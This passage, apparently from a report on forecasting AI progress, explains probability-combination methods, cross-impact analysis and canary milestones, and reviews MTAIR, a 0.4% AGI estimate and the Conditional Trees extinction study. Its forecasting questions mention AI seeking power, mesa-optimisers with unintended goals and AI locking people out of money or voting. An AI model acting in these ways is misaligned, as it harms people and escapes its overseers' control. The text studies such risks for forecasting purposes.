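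Noisy-OR suits alternative routes to the same milestone. If one training method has a 0.6 chance of producing planning and another has a 0.5 chance, and there are no other routes, trying both gives a chance of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) states two conditions for using it: each cause must be able to produce the effect without the others, and its chance of doing so must not depend on which others are present. A prerequisite fails the first condition by definition. For example, a restaurant that needs both a gas connection and a licence can't open with only the gas connected.

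Noisy-AND treats the parents as conditions that all have to hold. *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019) gives the formula

$$P(Y \mid x) = \prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} c_i \prod_{i:\,x_i = 0} s_i$$

where $c_i$ is the chance that condition $i$, once met, does its part, and $s_i$ is the chance that something else takes its place if it is not met. Suppose hacking requires both coding and planning. For coding, let $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, and for planning, let $c = 0.8$ and $s = 0.05$. The table compares the results with a noisy-OR in which coding has a strength of 0.8, planning has 0.5 and there are no other causes.

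| What AI systems can do | Hacking under noisy-OR | Hacking under noisy-AND |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.005 |
| coding only | 0.8 | 0.045 |
| planning only | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.72 |

A regulator who saw progress in coding would already expect AI to win the competition under noisy-OR, but could wait until AI can also plan under noisy-AND. If $s$ is 0 for planning, hacking is impossible without it, so planning is a bottleneck. Experts who look for bottlenecks could ask for $s$ directly: "If AI never learns to plan, how likely is it that something else will substitute for planning?"

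Some versions of noisy-AND are too strict for AI milestones. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) treats the effect as certain once every condition holds, which means setting every $c$ to 1. This halves the number of questions, but it rules out cases where, for example, an AI company has all the parts of a hacking system but no reason to put them together.

Drury and colleagues object that both rules assume each parent acts independently of the others, which experts often don't believe. They propose sorting the parents into groups, asking about every combination within a group, and assuming independence only between groups. With six yes-or-no parents in two groups of three, experts give 16 probabilities instead of 64. This method would suit a milestone for which memory and planning are useful only together, while cheap computing helps with or without them.

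### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is a way to get probabilities from experts without first deciding how several causes combine. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 and first used it in a board game. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether an event happened, then turned over the event's card to see how it changed the chances of other events.

*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes the version for experts. Each expert first estimates the probability that each event will occur by some year. For each pair of events, the organisers then ask, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" A computer goes through the events in random order and uses a random number to decide whether each one occurs. After each decision, it adjusts the odds of the other events to match the experts' answers. It repeats this process many times and counts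 how often each event occurs.

Experts can easily give answers that contradict each other. Suppose they give event n a probability of 0.50 and event m 0.60. In 100 imagined futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60, so both must happen in at least 10 and can happen in at most 50. The probability of n given m therefore has to lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or 0.17 and 0.83. In general,

$$\frac{P(n) + P(m) - 1}{P(m)} \;\le\; P(n \mid m) \;\le\; \frac{P(n)}{P(m)}$$

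An expert who answers 0.9 has to change either that answer or one of the starting probabilities. These limits apply only if the starting probabilities already account for the chance that the other events happen. Some organisers instead ask for the probability of each event assuming none of the others has happened, so organisers must tell the experts which kind of probability they want.

Answers can pass this check and still be incoherent, as in Gordon's own sample matrix on the chemical industry. It gives falling returns on conventional research a starting probability of 0.20 and a shift of chemical research to computers a starting probability of 0.25. If returns fall, the probability of the shift rises to 0.50, so the probability of both is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. If the shift happens, the probability of falling returns drops to 0.05, so the probability of both is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. These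 two figures should be equal, but the first is eight times the second.

Yet a sensible expert could believe both answers, because falling returns may push companies towards computers, and computers may then restore the returns. The expert has described what each event would cause if it came first, but the arithmetic treats the answers as probabilities of two events in the same period, in no particular order. Gordon's simulation doesn't fully resolve this. When he made the shift to computers certain, the probability of falling returns was 0.13 instead of the 0.05 in the matrix. One likely reason is that in about half the runs, the program processes falling returns before the shift, so the shift can't affect them.

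Contradictions can also involve three or more events. Suppose experts give three rival designs a 50% chance each of dominating AI by 2035, and say that any one of them would rule out the other two. Each pair is coherent, since two mutually exclusive events can each have a 50% chance, but the three chances add up to 150%. Such problems are hard to spot by eye among dozens of milestones, so Salo and colleagues recommend calculating, before each new question, the range of answers that the earlier ones still allow. They also suggest asking how many times more likely one event becomes if another happens. This ratio is the same in both directions, so 34 milestones would need 561 answers instead of 1,122, but the answers would contain no information about the direction of the arrows.

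Even 561 answers are a lot to give. Gordon's version needs 1,560 judgements for a 40-event matrix, and he warns that the "chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He also concedes that nobody has proved conditional probabilities to be more accurate than ordinary ones, and that pairwise judgements leave out cases in which three events matter together. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* encourages AI companies to use the method before important decisions, such as releasing a new model, but found no empirical studies of its accuracy.

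A popular variant, cross-impact balances, does not use probabilities. Experts rate each influence from −3 to 3, and a scenario is consistent if no factor would get a higher total score in a different state. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies this method to 2025 to 2050, with language models in place of human experts. Salo and colleagues consider the consistency test too strict for assessing risks. In one published example, only 3 of 324 scenarios passed, and they construct other examples in which none does. Analysts who look only at the consistent scenarios may overlook an unlikely but possible disaster.

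### When AI speeds up AI research

Many people expect AI systems to speed up AI research, which would produce better AI systems, which would speed up research further. On a graph, this is a loop. A fuzzy cognitive map can contain loops, as in the example of the shark and the dolphins, but a Bayesian network can't.

Suppose automation means that AI systems do most AI research, and fast progress means that the leading systems improve unusually quickly that year. Experts give automation a probability of 0.5 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. They give fast progress a probability of 0.7 if research is automated and 0.3 if it is not. Multiplying one entry from each table, as the factorisation requires, gives 0.35 for automation with fast progress, 0.03 for automation with slow progress, 0.15 for fast progress without automation and 0.63 for neither. These four cases cover every possibility,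 so the results should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.16.

Giving each year its own copy of the nodes removes the loop between automation and progress, because every arrow then points forwards in time. Automation at the start of 2027 affects progress during 2027, which affects automation at the start of 2028, and so on. Analysts call this a dynamic Bayesian network.

Suppose that research is not automated at the start of 2027, and that once automated, it stays so. The chance of fast progress in 2027 is then 0.3, and the chance of automation by the start of 2028 is

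$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.22$$

The chance of fast progress in 2028 is

$$0.22 \times 0.7 + 0.78 \times 0.3 \approx 0.39$$

and the same calculation gives about 0.46 for 2029. If automation had no effect on progress, the figure would stay at 0.3 every year. Unlike the steps of a fuzzy cognitive map, these steps have a stated length, so the network can give a probability for each year.

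With yearly steps, automation that arrives in February can't affect progress until the following January, so the network would underestimate a feedback that works within months. Monthly steps would avoid this, but experts would then have to judge how much can change in a month. The calculation also uses the same probabilities every year. If a shortage of chips or electricity slowed research in 2029, automation might add much less to progress than it did in 2028. The experts would then have to supply new tables or add a node for the shortage.

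## What happened when people put numbers on maps of AI's future?

Researchers have made at least three serious attempts to put dates or probabilities on a map of AI's future. One drew on many experts, one planned to but got only as far as rehearsals, and one relied on two people's own estimates. All three concern transformative AI, which loosely means AI that changes society dramatically.

### Distilling many forecasts into one map

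Some technologies are too distant to forecast directly. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, argues that Delphi panels, prediction markets and superforecasters can date technologies that are fairly close, but not those that depend on others nobody has built. His method, judgmental distillation mapping, asks people to forecast only the nearer ones and calculates the rest:

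1. The forecaster who runs the study collects trends, existing forecasts, survey answers and scenarios.
2. The forecaster breaks this material into pieces and gives each expert the relevant ones. For example, an expert may see a chart that extends a trend into the future. If she finds it unreasonable, she explains why and describes the trend she expects.
3. Over several rounds of questionnaires and interviews, the forecaster reduces the answers to a graph of about 6 to 30 technologies. The arrows show which technologies affect which, and how strongly.
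4. Experts or forecasters give a range of dates, with probabilities, for each technology at the start of the graph.
5. A computer draws random dates from these ranges many times and works out when each later technology would follow.

Suppose planning needs both better memory and cheap computing, and arrives two years after the later of them. Memory will come in 2028 or 2032 and cheap computing in 2029 or 2031, each with even odds and independently. The later of the two then comes in 2029, 2031, 2032 or 2032, so planning comes in 2031, 2033, 2034 or 2034, which averages 2033. Adding two years to the average date of the inputs would give 2032. If either input were enough, the average would be 2031. The experts' view of how the arrows combine therefore moves the average date for planning by two years, with the same forecasts for memory and computing.

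Gruetzemacher's 2019 map was only an illustration. He assigned the input dates at random and warned readers not to take the result as a forecast. His doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2020), demonstrates this method and a second mapping method. He also questioned leading experts on particular branches of AI. The results include forecasts from two of the techniques he tried.

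The dissertation is evidence that a researcher can complete such a study, but not that its dates are accurate. Gruetzemacher had suggested testing accuracy with targets due within one to three years. That would test the input forecasts fairly but the arrows less well, because people would directly forecast most technologies expected that soon, while the arrows produce the later dates.

Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that the method is expensive and leaves a lot to the judgement of the person running it. They choose each expert's questions and decide how to merge the answers, so a reader who sees a surprising date can't easily tell whether it came from the experts or from the merging. Two teams could check this by separately merging the answers from the same interviews.

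### A map of what people disagree about

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project mapped arguments rather than technologies. It began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which funded it for a year, and also drew on outside volunteers. The team started from a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes the larger model that followed.

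The left side of the MTAIR graph contains questions such as how fast computer hardware will improve. These affect how and when HLMI arrives, which affects the chance of various catastrophes. One disputed question is whether HLMI will act as an agent with goals. The answer affects whether it would try to improve itself or design successors. That affects how suddenly its abilities would grow, and so how much time people would have to correct mistakes.

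The team built the graph in Analytica, a program for decision models, from a literature review and its own understanding, with comments from other researchers. Experts did not draw the graph together, and the same is true of Cremer and Whittlestone's map. Unlike in that map, an arrow from A to B in the team's graph means that information about A should change one's probability for B, whether or not A causes B. That is enough to work out how worried to be if hardware improves quickly. But the team also hoped to estimate whether a given safety approach would prevent a catastrophe, which requires the relevant arrows to be causal.

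The plan was to ask experts for probabilities, let users replace any they disagreed with, and run the model many times to estimate a date for transformative AI or the chance of a given catastrophe. The team made little progress with questioning experts. When it described its plans for doing so, it had tried its exercises only on its own members. The 2022 report's statement that the software "can incorporate probability estimates" describes a feature of the program, not a forecast.

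The team's main exercise came from anthropology. A participant receives cards with terms about AI and its risks, sorts them into groups that seem useful, and explains the choices aloud. Participants can add missing terms, or copy a card that belongs in two groups. The interviewer learns what each person means by a term before asking anyone for a probability. The team thought this necessary because predictions of when HLMI will arrive are of little use if the people making them define HLMI differently or reject the concept.

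The team also gives the example of whether "mesa-optimisers" will emerge. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may not be the one its developers intended. Researchers disagree about what counts as one. People who don't already worry about the problem may not understand the question well enough to answer, so the average answer would mostly reflect the views of people who do.

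The team had no good way to summarise the sorting sessions except in long discussions. It also expected to struggle to get time from the leading researchers, whose views it wanted most. It was unsure whether numbers would be worth the effort, since the map of concepts might be more useful than any estimates.

One proposed safeguard was to include doubts about the model in the model itself, such as doubts about how far anyone can trust long-term forecasts. Suppose the graph gives a catastrophe a 70% chance, but an analyst thinks there is only a 50% chance that the graph is a good guide, and would estimate 20% if it isn't. Her final estimate is then 45%. Reporting this is more honest than reporting 70%, but it depends heavily on the 50% and the 20%, neither of which came from an AI expert.

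### Extracting graphs from texts

Experts have already written down many of their arguments, so a program could collect those instead of asking for new ones. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a thesis that continues MTAIR's work, uses language models to do this in two stages. A model first extracts the claims in a text and the links between them, then adds probabilities to turn the result into a Bayesian network. Meyer applied the system to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI and reports that it reduced weeks of work to minutes.

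*Appendix M* of the thesis reports that the system's F1 score for structure was about 0.75 to 0.80 on well-structured arguments. This score combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items the system found. If a text contained ten links and the system returned ten, eight of them correct, the score would be 0.8. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers. The system's probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases.

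Meyer acknowledges that these figures are preliminary. The appendix does not include the number of texts they are based on, and Meyer ran out of time to build the planned test set of more than 100 arguments.

People don't agree perfectly on this task either. Two people separately extracted graphs by hand from the same texts, including a 2022 paper, described in *Appendix N*, on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. They agreed on about 85% of the main causal links and 70% of the nodes, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6. A writer who says that something is "likely" leaves the reader to choose a number, so an extracted probability partly reflects the judgment of whoever extracted it.

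The number of arrows leaving a node depends on how finely someone divides the ideas, as it does on Cremer and Whittlestone's map. *Appendix M* gives two reasonable graphs of the same passage, and "advanced AI" has one outgoing arrow in the first and two in the second. An interviewer could ask the writer which graph is closer to what they meant, but a program that works only from the text can't.

### Ten estimates and a 0.4% chance

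Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an essay contest, without consulting a panel or drawing a branching graph. The contest, held by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043. It defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must also be in large-scale use by 2043.

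They listed ten things that have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Each entry in the right-hand column is the product of the estimates up to and including that row.

| Step | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below 25 dollars an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
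| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% | 0.4% |

Sanders worked at OpenAI, had a doctorate in applied physics, and had researched semiconductors and won prizes in forecasting competitions. Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK. Their backgrounds are most relevant to the five technical steps. Those steps alone bring the probability down to about 1%, so the estimate is still very low if a reader dismisses everything they write about war and regulation.

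The lowest estimate, 16% for running costs, rests on a calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that hardware will improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. To close the remaining thousandfold gap, AGI would have to need at most about a thousandth of the computation they attribute to a brain. They are 80% sure it will need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the brain's computation. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve over powers of ten, the chance of needing a thousandth or less is about 17%, close to their estimate. If hardware improved by a factor of 1,000 instead, the same rough calculation would give 26%.

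Their estimate is far below most others. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, which implies at least even odds before 2043. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since many of those forecasts don't require robots, large-scale use or a price limit. But dropping the steps for running costs, robots and mass production raises the estimate only to 9%. The rest of the disagreement must be about algorithms, learning and derailment.

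### Does a long chain force a low answer?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the obvious objection themselves: "Any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds." If all ten steps have the same probability, the results are:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

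Few people could explain why they gave a step a probability of 0.8 rather than 0.9, yet over ten steps, using 0.9 about triples the combined probability. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but errors from a general tendency towards caution accumulate. If Meyer's system estimated ten true values of 0.8 as 0.65, an error within its usual margin, the product would fall from 11% to 1%.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the right answer, even when the product is small, if every step is necessary and each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded. People who estimate long chains can easily get either condition wrong.

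The second is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose AI research is either easy or hard, with even odds. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 0.95 chance, and if it is hard, each has a 0.65 chance. Someone who considers any step by itself will give it 0.8, and the product of ten such estimates is 11%. The correct answer averages the two cases:

$$0.5 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.65^{10} \approx 0.31$$

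Nine successes would be strong evidence that the research is easy, so the estimate for the tenth step should be 0.94. An estimator who writes 0.8 is forgetting to account for that evidence.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did condition their estimates. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. They also point out that conditioning doesn't always raise the total probability, because earlier success can make later steps less likely. A country that saw its rival about to build AGI might start a war, and frightened voters might demand regulation, so they lowered their estimates of the chances of avoiding each.

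The main dispute is how much the AI that passes the first two steps would help with the next three. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to speed up robotics, but doubt it would do much for chip efficiency, which is already close to physical limits. Someone more hopeful might assign 50% to running costs, 80% to robots and 70% to production. The overall probability would then be 2.5%, about six times their estimate but still below the judges' range.

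The other condition is that every step is necessary, which is false if the chain leaves out an alternative route. The step about learning might have one. Even if AI learns a trade no faster than a person does, a company could train one system for several years and then copy it a million times. If a reader gives this a 30% chance of working where fast learning fails, the estimate for the step rises from 40% to 58%, and the total from 0.4% to 0.6%. To justify a high forecast, a critic would need several such routes, or one that avoids many steps at once.

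Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think they have avoided this problem by wording the steps generally. They name no particular algorithm, for instance, although they assume AGI will run on ordinary transistors.

A good reply to the objection as a whole is that leaving out the steps doesn't remove the uncertainty. Someone who simply says 30%, and who agrees that all ten steps are necessary, has in effect given them an average probability of about 89% each. Seeing that number may change her mind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that this happened to them, since 0.4% was much lower than they would have guessed.

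But the chain doesn't automatically deserve more trust than the guess. Many people avoid giving probabilities above 95%, even to near-certainties. Twenty steps at 95% each multiply to 36%, so an author could lower a forecast just by splitting the same future into more steps. An author could also raise it the same way, by listing everything that has to go wrong for AGI not to arrive by 2043. Anyone who builds a chain should therefore build the opposite one too. If the two totals don't add up to about 100%, some of the estimates are wrong.

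### What did the numbers add?

In judgmental distillation mapping, numbers add dates to the arrows. A map without numbers can show that planning depends on memory and cheap computing. With the dates in the earlier example, a regulator who saw memory arrive in 2028 could also expect planning in 2031 or 2033. The dates are useful only if the forecasts and the two-year delay are about right, and nobody seems to have checked this for a real map of AI.

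MTAIR had few numbers and gained little from them, but preparing to ask for them exposed vague definitions in its map. People can accept a node called "HLMI" for years while meaning different things by it, but someone has to define it before they can give it a probability.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gained the most from using numbers. Their ten requirements are all sensible and would seem equally important without estimates. The estimates imply that ruling out a depression would raise the overall probability only from 0.40% to 0.42%, whereas certainty that the running-cost requirement will be met would raise it to 2.5%. Even a reader who rejects 0.4% as a forecast can conclude that running costs deserve much more study than depressions.

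## Which milestones give the most useful warning?

A regulator can watch only a few milestones closely. Cremer and Whittlestone originally proposed choosing those with the most outgoing arrows, and their 2021 version also includes bottlenecks. The two criteria can select different milestones even on a very small map.

Suppose the target event, T, is a wave of automated break-ins. An AI system that can recall a month of its own work (A) could later finish a fifty-step plan (B), tutor a pupil for a year (C) or handle a family's paperwork (D). A system that can find flaws in software (E) could later exploit them (F). B and F each lead to T. Assume that no system can reach B, C or D without A, or F without E.

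The organisers can't find the bottlenecks by counting outgoing arrows, which would favour A, with three, over E, with one. If break-ins require both planning and exploits, they require both A and E, so E is as much a bottleneck as A. If either planning or exploits would be enough, neither A nor E is a bottleneck, because attackers could take the other route. The experts therefore first need to say whether T needs both inputs or only one.

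Two of A's arrows also have nothing to do with break-ins. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) partly allow for this when they describe canaries as milestones that unlock many others "that are prerequisites for the event in question". By that definition, only A's arrow to B counts, so A and E are tied. *Power indices of influence games and new centrality measures for social networks* (2013) describes the same problem in a real network of girls and their preferred dining partners. One girl had many outgoing links but could influence only four others, while another did not have many links but was essential for reaching distant groups.

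### Splitting a milestone changes the count

Suppose an expert in computer security joins the workshop and splits F into three milestones: exploiting flaws in phones, in web servers and in office networks. All three depend on E, so E now has three outgoing arrows and ties with A, even though nothing about AI has changed.

The workshop could also split A into storing, retrieving and updating memories. If planning, tutoring and paperwork each need all three skills, each new node has three arrows, so three canaries replace the original one. If each task needs a different one of the skills, each new node has only one arrow, so the original canary disappears.

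Dividing milestones more finely affects bottlenecks less. However many parts the security expert splits F into, nobody can reach any of them without E. Cremer and Whittlestone expect researchers to break poorly understood milestones into parts as they learn more, and they accept that newly discovered connections may turn other nodes into canaries. A high count may therefore partly reflect which areas people have studied most closely.

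Public health researchers have the same difficulty with causal maps of problems such as obesity. In *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023) tested two more elaborate ways of ranking the factors on a map of body weight and social norms. One counts how many of the shortest causal chains between other factors run through a given factor. The other measures the length of the shortest chains from that factor to the others. The researchers redrew the map in four ways a modeller could reasonably have chosen, such as by adding intermediate steps or merging two feedback loops, and concluded that neither ranking reliably identified the same factors across the five versions. They didn't test out-degree, but the break-in example shows that it has the same weakness.

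Some evidence supports the other side. In *Quantifying a Systems Map*, McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues (2016) found that known drivers of childhood obesity were among the most central factors on a map that a group had built. But people who know that a factor matters will probably draw more arrows to and from it, so this result doesn't show that the method would find a driver nobody knew about.

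A more sophisticated formula may not help much. According to *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), there are hundreds of measures of a node's importance and more than forty new ones a year, but researchers have systematically validated only a few. In *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, Dablander and Hinne (2019) found that several common measures correlate only weakly with causal influence. The exception was eigenvector centrality, which gives a node more weight if its neighbours are important. They were mainly concerned with networks whose links have no direction, so the result applies only loosely to a map with arrows.

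Counting outgoing arrows may also be better suited to choosing where to intervene than to giving warning. *Mendelian randomization and causal networks for systematic analysis of omics* (2020), which deals with biological networks, suggests that nodes with many outgoing arrows and long chains of effects may be good targets for intervention. Nodes with many incoming arrows may be better for prediction, since they capture the effects of several others. A warning is a prediction, so a regulator might learn more from a milestone that depends on many advances than from one that makes many advances possible, though the milestone that depends on many advances will usually come later.

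### How much would the milestone change the forecast?

A more direct approach is to ask how much the probability of T would change once people knew whether a milestone, M, had been reached. The change can go either way, so its informativeness is the average of the two squared changes, weighted by how likely each is:

$$I(M) = P(M)\,[P(T \mid M) - P(T)]^2 + P(\text{not } M)\,[P(T \mid \text{not } M) - P(T)]^2$$

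The squares are necessary because the unsquared changes always average to zero. If they didn't, the forecaster would already expect to revise the forecast in one direction and should do so now.

Suppose T has a probability of 20%. One milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and would raise T to 35% if it did and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Both changes are 15 percentage points, so the milestone scores 0.15², or 0.0225. A second milestone has only a 2% chance of arriving but would raise T to 90%. If it didn't arrive, T would fall to about 18.6%. Its score is

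$$0.02 \times 0.7^2 + 0.98 \times 0.014^2 \approx 0.010$$

The second milestone would be far more alarming if it happened, but the first is more than twice as informative, because the second will probably never happen and its absence means little. A milestone that completely settled whether T happens would get the highest possible score, 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8).

The same calculation works for the break-ins. Suppose A and E each have an even chance, independently, and that B always follows A and F always follows E. If T needs both routes, its probability starts at 25%, then rises to 50% if A happens and falls to 0% if it doesn't. If either route is enough, T starts at 75%, then rises to 100% if A happens and falls to 50% if it doesn't. A scores 0.0625 in both cases, and so does E, although it has fewer arrows. A milestone that isn't a bottleneck can therefore be just as informative as one that is,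 but it is less useful for prevention, because blocking A would rule out the break-ins only if T needed both routes.

A bottleneck can also be almost uninformative if everybody already expects it. If E had a 90% chance of happening and T needed both routes, A would score about 0.20 and E only 0.02, even though the break-ins would be impossible without E.

### Measurable, still ahead and early enough

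Milestones that AI systems have already reached score zero, since forecasts should already reflect them. AI changes quickly, so the organisers should check their list against current systems just before they choose. They should also drop any milestone whose arrival nobody could confirm, and any that only the company concerned could confirm, unless that company has agreed to report it.

The informativeness formula doesn't account for timing, so a break-in would get the maximum score as a warning of itself. A useful milestone also needs enough lead time before the target event. Suppose A comes three years before T and B comes six months before. A ministry needs six months to confirm that a milestone has arrived and get funding, then two years to train inspectors. If it starts when A arrives, it finishes six months early. B may be a more reliable sign, but a ministry that waits for it finishes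 two years late.

Cremer and Whittlestone concede that some canaries could lead to very rapid progress and leave little time to respond. It therefore makes sense to first rule out the milestones that would come too late, then compare how informative the others are. Lead times are uncertain, so experts should give a range. If they estimate one to six years, a ministry that needs two and a half years to prepare can't assume it will be ready.

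### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, has come closest to testing this approach on AI. Its target event was human extinction because of AI by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that leads to such an event, and its links do not have to be causal.

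The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. They then thought of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise this probability a lot. They chose the best one, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened, and did the same for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

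The interviewers and several colleagues then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, though they left a few unfinished. One expert had suggested a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over some important part of their lives, and the response is inadequate. The finished question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do at least one of several things, such as keeping 1% of the population from their money for a year or preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This version is much easier to check, but it omits the inadequate response.

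Eight superforecasters rated each question in about a minute, and the researchers used these ratings, among others, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts also rated random selections from the shortlist, so each question had only four to six expert ratings.

McCaslin and colleagues used a measure from information theory instead of the squared change. It is the expected share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove. The two milestones in the earlier example would score about 15% and 5% on this scale, so their order is the same. The table gives some of the average scores.

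| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI locks many people out of money, voting or other necessities | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no highly capable AI system shows good evidence of sharing human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
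| By 2030, AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test (from a forecasting platform) | 0.27% | 0.15% |

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

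The comparison favours the interview questions because most of them had passed a filter for informativeness, whereas McCaslin and colleagues chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The researchers point out that the platforms weren't trying to find informative questions. A fairer test would have applied the same filter to all 265 platform questions the researchers had collected.

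One superforecaster's answer also had a large effect. This person gave the 2030 lock-out only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without it, the ninefold advantage would fall to about sixfold. The same answer would have scored only about 5% of the maximum if measured by squared change.

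The ratings weren't stable either. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the quick scores and the later ones was only 0.03. Every superforecaster who gave a quick rating to a question about revenue from deep learning scored it zero, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. More careful thought or changes to the wording of a few questions may explain some of the difference, but a panel still shouldn't discard milestones on the basis of one-minute judgements.

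The study shows that interviewers who ask for informative questions can get questions that a few forecasters consider informative. Those forecasters were predicting how much they would change their minds, and people may not react as they expect. All eight also thought extinction very unlikely, at 0.25% on average, compared with 17% among the experts. The last two columns of the table differ so much that a panel should publish separate scores for each camp. A single ranking would hide that an event may be important evidence to one camp and almost irrelevant to the other.

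Many of the superforecasters' top questions concern harm rather than capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments worried about extinction may be overvaluing signs such as new capabilities and investment. A canary workshop that considered only capabilities would miss signs based on harm. But a million deaths would be a very late warning for anyone who wanted to prevent deaths on that scale. The experts also rated the questions for 2050 and 2070 as much more informative than those for 2030 (an average of 5.9%, compared with 0.63%), while the superforecasters saw little difference. The experts' ratings suggest that waiting for better evidence would leave less time to act.

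In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasts. It also has four conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if an indicator happens and if it doesn't. These could show whether a larger group finds the same events informative. From 2030, when some of the outcomes are known, McCaslin and colleagues could also ask their original participants whether they had changed their minds as much as they predicted. The researchers consider the full procedure too laborious for most uses, and suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each.

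### False alarms and missed warnings

Suppose a ministry starts preparing for T as soon as its chosen milestone arrives. The table shows the results of this policy for each of the two milestones from the earlier example, across 1,000 possible futures, 200 of which contain T.

| | Milestone with a 50% chance | Milestone with a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and T follows | 175 | 18 |
| False alarm | 325 | 2 |
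| T without an alarm | 25 | 182 |

The rare milestone almost never causes a false alarm, but the ministry would miss 91% of the cases in which T happens. With the common milestone, it would miss only 12.5% of them, but nearly two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

The better choice depends on how much preparing costs and how much it saves. If preparing costs 1 million dollars, and being prepared for T saves more than about 3 million, the common milestone is better. If it saves more than 20 million, the ministry shouldn't wait for either milestone, because T has a 5% chance even when the common milestone doesn't arrive, and a 5% chance of saving more than 20 million is worth more than 1 million. Milestones are therefore most useful when preparation is too expensive to begin without some evidence but worthwhile once the evidence arrives.

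Cremer and Whittlestone prefer a low threshold for calling something a canary. They would rather spend slightly too much on monitoring milestones that turn out not to matter than miss a chance to anticipate a major change. This is reasonable for monitoring, which may take only a few analysts. They acknowledge that a wrong map can waste resources and draw attention away from more important problems, but argue that governments would otherwise rely on individual scholars' guesses, which they expect to be wrong more often. That is plausible, but nobody has compared the two.

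A low threshold also leads to a longer list of milestones, which makes a false alarm more likely. If a regulator watches ten milestones, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 65%. Requiring two alarms before acting would reduce the chance of acting on false alarms alone to 26%, but the regulator would act later and miss more real cases.

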